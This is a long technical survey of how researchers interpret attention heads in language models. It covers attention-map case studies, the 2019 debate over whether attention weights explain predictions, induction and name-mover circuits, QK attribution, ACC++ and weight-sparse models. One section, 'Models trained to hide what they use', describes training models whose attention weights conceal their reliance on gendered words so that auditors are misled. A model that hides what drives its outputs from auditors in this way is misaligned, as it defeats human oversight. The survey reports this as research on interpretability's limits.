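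When Luger and colleagues put one year after another into the same prompt, the head gave a strong weight only to those from 1000 to 1986. The maps and the features had suggested that it joined every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the tokenizer splits in the same way. The researchers found the cutoff only by running this test, and they don't explain it.

The third head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where its attention weights were largest contained one. The maps gave only a vague idea of what it was doing, and its queries, keys and outputs formed a single cloud with no clusters. The features were more helpful. In multiple-choice questions, sentiment labelling and dialogue, the head matched a feature for being about to give some piece of information with a feature that marked this information as relevant, then copied the information. These features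 differ from one kind of text to another, but the head's key matrix maps features for different kinds of relevant content to similar vectors. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, but they have looked at only a few examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it.

### What "a" had to do with Zambia

The fourth head put most of its weight on names of places, people and teams, in combinations that made little sense at first. It linked the basketball player Jason Kidd to the Knicks but not to the Nets, the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head detects things that don't belong together. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all five were in one country, when one was somewhere else. In 98% of the sentences, the head put more weight from the country's name on the foreign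 city than on any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The head's query and key matrices produce this effect. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). After the head turns the country's vector into a query and the cities' vectors into keys, the average is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero.

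The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the examples with large weights mentioned no places, and others mentioned only places that belonged together. In one text, the head put 0.87 of its attention weight from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on "a" in "we've had a real laugh", for no reason a reader could have guessed from those words.

The text, about a trip to Zambia, had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" back to that name and written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The fourth head then compared Ivory Coast with Zambia and detected a mismatch, just as it had with the cities. Luger and colleagues checked this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10.

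An attention map labels its rows and columns with tokens, but a head compares residual stream vectors, which after the first layer also contain whatever earlier layers have added. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that such a vector almost surely identifies the whole text up to that point, so the vector at "a" can hold information about much more than the word "a". GPT-2's sink is a simpler example, since the model's later heads respond to a signal that the first layer wrote. A map can therefore show accurately where a head reads without showing what information it reads there. This is probably a greater problem in middle and late layers, where more has been added. Luger and colleagues found token patterns easier to read in early layers.

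The account of "a" is also incomplete. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight on "a" was only 0.27. That is well above the figure for Zambia, as they expected, but a mismatch with Zambia doesn't explain why the weight was so much higher for Ivory Coast than for most of the others. The rest of the text may be part of the reason, since a weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. A head could follow a rule such as "read from a city if there is one, and otherwise from a person". Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time, and they point out that this would miss any rule that depends on competition between positions.

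## Experiments that alter attention weights

A researcher can also overwrite attention weights and see whether the model's output changes. Several groups did this in 2019, in a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of them used bidirectional recurrent networks, which are older and simpler than current language models. These networks process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector at each word, so every vector can hold information about the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each vector one weight and computes the weighted sum, which a final step turns into a prediction.

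### Shuffling the weights and searching for rivals

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for treating attention weights as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on text classification (of texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital notes), question answering, and inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

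For the first condition, they compared the weights with gradients and with deletion scores. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of words in a text and asks whether the two measures put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the recurrent models, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. On long film reviews it was 0.37, which means the two measures ordered a little over two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. Deletion scores gave similar results. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the average $\tau$ with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the recurrent models because the recurrent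 network mixes information from many words into each vector before the attention layer weighs them.

For the second condition, they kept the vectors fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had originally had a large weight. They then had a program search for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum.

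In one negative film review, the original attention weights emphasised "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", but the model gave a score of 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the weights usually changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the notes were near-certain signs of the disease. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance, that many irrelevant words could lower $\tau$, and that the model's attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the rival weights.

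### Zeroing the largest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), an independent study, used a less demanding test. It examined only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others so that they summed to 1 again, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in reviews of films, products and businesses, choosing from five or ten possible answers.

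Removing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision of recurrent models that gave weights to whole sentences. This may be partly because several sentences in a text can each support the same answer.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. If the largest weights matter most, removing them first should change the decision after only a few removals. This order usually took fewer removals than a random one, but ordering the weights by gradient, ignoring their size, did better. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the size order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without such mixing, the size order did about as well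 as the gradient order or better, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about recurrent networks.

Even a better ranking might not make a useful explanation. Some of the models gave weights to hundreds of words, and Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of them before a model's decision changed. A person would have trouble learning anything from a list that long.

### Four tests in reply

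Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but objected to their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the rest of the network and chosen new ones separately for each text. Nobody had shown that one trained model could produce such weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent models for binary classification.

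Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test replaces a model's learned attention weights with equal weights for every word. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets because testing a model that does about as well without its learned weights reveals little about whether those weights explain its predictions.

The second test measures how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them, using eight trained models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' weights were similar on short film reviews. But they varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so very different rival weights are less surprising in those cases.

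The third test copied the recurrent model's attention weights into a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights are largest on informative words, they should help this model too.

The fourth trains a complete rival model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

$$\text{difference in prediction} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention weights}$$

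where a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. The table gives F1 scores with $\lambda = 0.001$ for the adversary. Its weights had an average divergence from the original's of between 0.58 and 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
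| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary results partly support both sides. On long film reviews, a single trained model with very different weights was as accurate as the original, so Jain and Wallace were right that such weights exist, and they can be found without detaching the attention layer. With less pressure to diverge ($\lambda = 0.0002$), even the diabetes adversary matched the original's score, at a divergence of 0.41. But for the same change in predictions, the trained adversaries' weights could not be moved as far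 as those in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, so the search results overstated how freely the weights can vary.

Wiegreffe and Pinter put more emphasis on the last row. The adversary's weights guided the word-by-word model poorly on three of the four datasets, while the original model's weights guided it best on those three and nearly best on the fourth. They conclude that ordinary attention weights capture something real about which words matter.

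That seems right, but it is a conclusion about the words rather than about the model. If the adversary puts most of its weight on "was", it may still be using good evidence, because in a recurrent network the vector at "was" can contain information about "waste" elsewhere in the review. The word-by-word model gets only the word "was", which is useless to it. The adversary's weights could therefore be a poor guide to the text and still be an accurate record of which vectors the adversary used.

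### What rival weights refute

The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one, which identifies the words responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that rival explanations don't matter to people who only need a plausible one. In that case, they say, researchers should ask people to judge the explanations, which Jain and Wallace had not done. They accept that rivals matter for faithful explanations, and say their own results should make researchers hesitate before treating attention weights as the one true account of how a model gets from input to output.

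Finding other attention weights that give the same prediction, like Brunner and colleagues' theorem, refutes only the claim that the model needed its particular weights. It doesn't show that the model used the other weights on the original run. In the film review, the vector at "waste" still had a large weight on that run. A trained adversary is even weaker evidence about the original model's run, because it is a different network.

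However, a recorded attention weight doesn't show whether it affected the model's output. Serrano and Smith's method tests this better because it removes a weight and reruns the last step of the same model. It can still miss a word that mattered if another word carries the same evidence. The same problem arises when researchers delete one of two equivalent words from a prompt.

### Models trained to hide what they use

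Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can train a model to produce harmless-looking attention weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \text{total attention weight on forbidden words}\right)$$

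The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention weight, and it rises steeply as their share of the weight approaches 100%. It doesn't penalise the model for using the words in some other way.

In one task, models had to identify a person's gender from a short biography, and the pronouns determined the right answer. An ordinary recurrent model put 96.8% of its attention weight on the pronouns and was always right. After training with the penalty, that share was below 0.000001% and the model was still always right, whereas a model trained without any pronouns was right only 63.3% of the time. BERT, a transformer, gave similar results even when Pruthi and colleagues penalised whichever head gave the forbidden words the most weight, so an auditor who checked its heads one by one would also have missed the pronouns. The method sometimes failed, as when the forbidden text was the whole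 film review that a model had to judge. The two simpler models then lost a lot of accuracy, while BERT lost almost none.

The recurrent model could get around the penalty by copying information about the pronouns into the vectors at neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero, it still got over 99% of cases right. A simpler model, which weighed the words' embeddings directly, could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. During training, it had instead developed much longer embeddings for the forbidden words. If a word's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01 but its vector becomes 50 times longer, it adds as much to the sum as before. Attention sinks are the reverse, with a large weight on a very short vector.

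Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether manipulated attention weights would fool people. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians, on data where most surgeons were men, and showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to the models' attention weights. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and 0% of the manipulated model's, though the two models were about equally accurate.

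It was also 0% for an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind, but the students didn't trust its highlights, which mostly fell on a single uninformative word. On average, they rated those highlights 1 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 2.67 for Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated model and 3 for the original. The highlights from Pruthi and colleagues' model were more convincing because they still picked out relevant words such as "medicine".

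These experiments show that an auditor who relies on attention maps needs to know how the developer trained the model, which a dishonest developer has good reason not to disclose. They do not show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

### How the debate spread

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed the papers that followed and found that researchers often disagreed without using comparable tasks, models or definitions. Neely and colleagues (2021) challenged Jain and Wallace's first condition. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and other standard methods, found only slight agreement between any two of them, and concluded that agreement between methods is a poor test. Ju and colleagues (2021) challenged the second condition along the same lines as Wiegreffe and Pinter, arguing that a network with overwritten weights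 no longer counts as a trained model. Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argued that attention weights alone can't causally explain a model's behaviour, because nobody can isolate the attention layer's effect from the rest of the network.

Other researchers thought the answer depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that changing the weights hurt performance significantly when the task involved a second text, as in translation or inference. When the task involved only one text, as in judging film reviews, they argued that the attention layer works more like a gate and its weights don't explain the model's reasoning. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) fits this pattern. It tried to train adversaries using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method but couldn't produce different attention weights for question answering and inference,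 so it tested the adversaries only on classification.

Translation is a useful test of this view because attention clearly helps there. When Pruthi and colleagues replaced learned attention with equal weights in an English-German model, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 24.4 to 18.5. But when they mildly penalized attention to the corresponding English words, the share of attention on those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0% and the model still scored 23.7. A task can therefore depend on attention even when the weights don't fall where a reader would expect.

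Bibal and colleagues also describe attempts to make attention explain models better. Some researchers changed the training of recurrent networks so that each vector stayed closer to its own word, and others trained models to put their attention weights on words that people had marked as important. The second method should make the weights more plausible, and in several studies it also improved accuracy. But Pruthi and colleagues also changed attention weights through training, and their models kept using the forbidden words. Agreement with human judgement is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

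### From one attention layer to many

Few of these studies tested transformers. Bibal and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how models with one attention head differ from models with many.

A recurrent network moves information between words before its attention layer, which is why making the attention weights equal often reduces its accuracy so little. In a transformer, information moves between token positions only through the attention heads. Making the weights equal within every head would probably do far more damage, so the objection that the model doesn't need its attention weights is much weaker for transformers.

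In a transformer, it is also harder to say which attention weights should count as the explanation. The recurrent classifiers had one final set of weights for each text, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with a set of weights at every position. Changing the weights in one layer also changes the vectors that later layers use to compute their weights, so a later head may compensate for the change or amplify it. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, only a simple final step followed the altered weights.

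Attention sinks can also make zeroing misleading. In the earlier example, a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a first token with a very short value vector and 0.1 on a name. If a researcher sets the first token's weight to zero and scales up the rest, the name's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution grows tenfold. The output changes greatly, so the researcher might conclude that the first token's content was important, when its weight was mainly keeping the name's contribution small.

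Serrano and Smith point out that their measure wouldn't work well for a language model. A changed decision is informative when there are five possible answers, but with tens of thousands of possible next tokens, almost any disturbance could change which one ranks highest.

### Directing attention towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, a preprint based on a student project, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried redistributing attention in language models. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks collect information from nearby words and pass it along the text. If so, and if attention to these function tokens is what limits the models, increasing that attention should help the models use earlier text.

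To test this, they added a fixed amount $\delta$ to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, before the softmax step. They tried values of $\delta$ up to 2 on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B (an open model from Meta) and two LLaMA-3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. They also checked that attention had moved, and report that the average attention weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24% with $\delta = 2$.

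This rise is smaller than one might expect, since adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, also matches the average Dangal and Shakya give elsewhere for all kinds of tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens. They give figures for only two of the models and did not repeat the check at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where relays should matter most.

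The predicted improvement mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no significant change. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call the result preliminary. OPT improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so its net change was about zero. Dangal and Shakya report these effects as changes in "degradation", which they define only as the decline of attention with distance, so it isn't clear what behaviour the figures measure.

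Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention reflects what a model does but doesn't cause it, and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors. They warn that software that saves memory by discarding tokens that have received little attention could therefore discard vectors the model still needs.

Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that raising attention to all function tokens in every head doesn't reliably help these small models. Heads do different things, so the same increase could help some and disrupt others, with an average effect close to zero. To find out what a particular head contributes, researchers usually ablate or alter that head alone.

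A second experiment tested whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded 84% of the time and the smaller LLaMA model 58.5%. LLaMA's attention declines more steeply than OPT's, so its lower score fits the idea that a steeper decline makes retrieval worse. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless present the result as strong evidence against such a link.

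Both models succeeded about 36% of the time when the fact was 10 tokens back and more often when it was 80 tokens back, even though average attention is much lower at the longer distance. This is better evidence for their view, but moving the fact further back also changed the spacing between the four facts, so the improvement may have nothing to do with attention.

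## Tracing why a head attends where it does

A head computes its attention weights from the residual stream, so a fuller explanation of why it attends from one token to another identifies the information at both positions that produced the weight, and how the head uses what it reads. Recording or overwriting the weight doesn't provide this explanation. Researchers can test one by removing the information thought to produce the weight and checking whether the attention shifts and the output changes.

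### Induction heads

When Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continued with "Sally". Some of its heads attended from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". An attention map can show this, but not how those heads found the token that followed the first "Aunt".

Elhage and colleagues worked out a mechanism for this in small models in 2021, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues looked for it in larger ones in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It needs heads in two different layers:

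1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head reads from "Sally" to the token just before it. It adds the information "the previous token was 'Aunt'" to the residual stream at "Sally".
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query at the second "Aunt" that matches any key containing that information. "Sally" therefore gets a high attention score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

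Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar and meaning can't help predict the next token. They found that these heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. Ablation showed that the heads were responsible for much of this ability in small models without feed-forward layers, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

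### Choosing between two names

Kevin Wang and colleagues explained a longer chain of heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads.

Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, as before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Some other heads in the circuit make the right answer less likely.

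Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences that mention three different people. The model kept 87% of its usual gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. When they removed the name movers instead, the model still did well, because "backup" name movers that had done little before began to copy the name. Testing the name movers only by removing them could therefore have made them look unimportant.

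Wang and colleagues established the connections between heads by path patching, which overwrites what one head passes to another with the value from a different prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, rechecked three of these connections without changing anything in the model. Their method starts from a score or a head and divides the credit for it among earlier components, separately for queries, keys and values. S-inhibition heads contributed to the name movers' queries on all 100 prompts, and were typically the largest contributor. They contributed to the same heads' keys only 48% of the time. The other two connections, into the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys, appeared in at least 95% of cases. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also report finding the main steps of the circuit by splitting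 the model's weight matrices into small parts.

Chen and colleagues found that a large contribution can be misleading. Components in the model's first layer were credited with large contributions on every prompt, and these barely changed when the researchers used sentences with three different names and no repeats. On those sentences, the circuit's heads in the next several layers appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The first layer evidently supplies something the model always uses, so its large contribution is little help in explaining how the model picks a name.

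### Matching features at both positions

Wang and colleagues studied one narrow task by hand, while Anthropic has tried to explain single answers to many kinds of prompts with attribution graphs. To make one, researchers replace the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce those layers' outputs with only a few features active at a time. The graph shows how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that these graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

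One reason for the low share is that the graphs treat attention weights as fixed numbers. This keeps the influences linear but leaves out why a head attended to one position rather than another. For "Aunt Sally", the graph had a strong arrow from "Sally" to the output "Sally", meaning that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues say that this is not a useful explanation and that the same gap made the graphs useless for many prompts.

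In *Progress on Attention*, an earlier Anthropic update presented as preliminary, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called attention patterns the core remaining problem. They also found that one job is often spread over several heads. Describing a layer's attention with features each tied to a single head usually took two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. An explanation may therefore have to start by finding the right group of heads.

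Kamath and colleagues do this by splitting each arrow in the graph among the heads that carry it. They use features from sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that no arrow passes through a chain of heads. Suppose a feature with direction $u_s$ and activation $f_s$ at position $s$ influences a feature with direction $u_t$ and activation $f_t$ at position $t$ in the next layer. Head $h$ contributes

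$$f_s\, f_t \left(u_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, u_s\right) a^{h}_{ts}$$

The part in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the first feature into the second, and $a^{h}_{ts}$ is the attention weight. The researchers pick the heads with large contributions and split those heads' attention scores into terms for pairs of features, a method they call QK attribution.

At the second "Aunt", the important heads combined two rules of thumb: attending to any name, and attending more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. The "Sally" position had a feature for such a name because earlier heads had copied information there from the first "Aunt". The scores of those earlier heads came mostly from a match between a first name and a title in front of it, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", rather than simply from attention to the previous position.

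To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of the chosen heads. The value vector at "Sally" was unchanged, so the heads could still have copied the name. Instead, the copying stopped completely, and the model predicted common names for aunts. This is much better evidence than the attention map, because it identifies what the heads matched and shows that the answer depended on it.

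Real heads also do more than in the textbook account of induction. When the aunt was called Mary Sue and the text ended in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", as expected of an induction head. The aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions also matched each other, and each match added independently to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues saw several weaker matches, and they call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

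### Multiple choice and yes-or-no questions

In another prompt, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, choosing (B) 1945 over 1776 and 1865. The original graph showed only that the model had copied the letter "B". QK attribution showed that the relevant heads tend to read from any token with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers report that they confirmed this mechanism by weakening the feature in the keys at option B and, in two further tests, also adding it at option A or option C.

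This doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The "correct answer" feature seemed to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace it further because too much of the relevant signal was in the part of the activations that the sparse autoencoders failed to reproduce.

Tracing worked better on a yes-or-no question. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two fit together, while others did so when they clashed, and each group wrote a different verdict into the residual stream. Replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the banana's colour and then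 compared, as they had expected. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A model can therefore judge a statement without first working out the answer. This may also apply to the researcher's question about 677, though nobody has shown that these heads deal with primes.

These results come from a few case studies, and the method has limits besides reconstruction error. Researchers can find the effects of competition between positions only by looking through the scores by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of position, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

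Heads can also compensate for one another. To stop the copying of "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they held all the other heads' attention weights fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect later heads start to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, much as the backup name movers took over in GPT-2.

### Two methods without sparse autoencoders

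In 2026, two groups looked for the reasons behind attention scores without training a second network, which avoids its reconstruction error. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property they think a head may be matching. For example, some heads pick out the fruits from a list when the prompt asks for fruits. Lee and colleagues collect the head's queries $q$ and its keys $k$ on many prompts and compute

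$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

The first average uses keys of items in the requested category, and the second uses keys of other items. Each average is a table of how strongly every number in the query goes together with every number in the key. Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever is the same for both kinds of item, and a standard matrix decomposition finds the few directions that contain the remaining difference.

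They first tried the method on small artificial models where they knew the right answer. The method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had enough room to keep the properties separate. Without enough room, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer tell them apart.

In Llama 3.1-8B, each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction. This may partly reflect the set-up, since the queries in each comparison all ask for the same category and are probably much alike. Lee and colleagues got stronger evidence by swapping the parts of two keys, such as a fruit's and an animal's, that lay in the five category directions. This moved much more attention to the wrong item than swapping the parts in five random directions did, but some attention stayed where it was, so the head was also using other information.

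A second task put nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held the jam. Some heads found the box partly by order (the jam came second, so they read from the second box) and partly by the identity of the object. Swapping either kind of information moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues could also calculate how much of each attention score the two kinds of information accounted for, and how much they left unexplained. The main weakness is that someone has to guess the property first, so the method would not have found the link between "a" and Zambia in Claude Haiku 3.5 unless a researcher had already suspected it.

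ACC++, the method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, needs no such guess. It takes its directions from the head's own weights by splitting the QK circuit into pairs of directions, one for the reading position $i$ and one for the position $j$ that it reads from:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(x_i^{\top} u_k)(v_k^{\top} x_j)$$

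Each earlier component may have written a signal along each direction. ACC++ estimates how much each signal raised the attention weight, then removes the signals one at a time, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the cause, then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote them, working back through the model. Because ACC++ measures the effect on the attention weight rather than the attention score, it accounts for competition between positions.

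All this takes only one run of the model. For the task with two names, the circuits in GPT-2 small had 85 components on average, compared with 205 for an earlier version of the method. That is still a lot to read, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts where it was strong, and had a language model judge whether the description also fitted new examples. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. These figures are generous, because a description passed if it fitted strong examples reliably more often than random ones.

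Franco and colleagues re-examined Wang and colleagues' circuit by tracing each prompt separately, and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, Kelly, comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the automatic description calls "second item in a parallel pair", and a name mover responds to that signal. When the right name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, that signal can't pick it out, and the same name mover responds to vaguer signals about repeated structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names.

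A single circuit for the whole task therefore averages over different ways of doing it. It can include the right heads even though the reason they attend to a name changes from sentence to sentence. Méloux and colleagues found several valid circuits for one behaviour in toy networks, but here the model itself seems to switch between procedures.

When a feed-forward layer writes an important signal, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the layer to write it. Its threshold comes from a rule of thumb, and its descriptions depend on a language model's judgement. Contrastive covariances give a cleaner test of a definite hypothesis about one head, but ACC++ is more useful when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for.

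### Models built to be readable

All of this is slow work on models that nobody designed to be studied. Developers could instead train models whose parts are easier to read. If that works without changing the basic architecture, some of the opacity of language models comes from how people usually train them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models much like GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many places.

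The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, replacing everything else with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing just the circuit from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on the task.

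One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end. This explanation leaves no features to label and has no reconstruction error.

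Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. The first head's queries are close to zero, so it gives nearly equal weight to every token. Its attention map would be an almost even grey, which wouldn't show that the head was counting brackets.

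The explanation also predicts that the model will fail to detect the inner list when the list is long. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

For a given total size, these models got worse at predicting text as their weights were made sparser. Larger models were both better at prediction and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Interpretation was also slow. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's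 time. They are now trying to train sparse models that mirror existing ordinary ones, which might avoid the inefficiency, but the results so far are preliminary.

Small circuits for chosen tasks don't show how much of the whole model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights from the feed-forward layers. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A good rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, apply to no more than half of the text, and keep working on text not used to write it.

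| Model | Training | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | sparse, on Python code | 15% |
| Small story model | sparse | 9.6% |
| Small story model | ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | ordinary | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced weights to zero. Ordinary training seems to make weights harder to interpret, but about 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse story model had no reliable rule either. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

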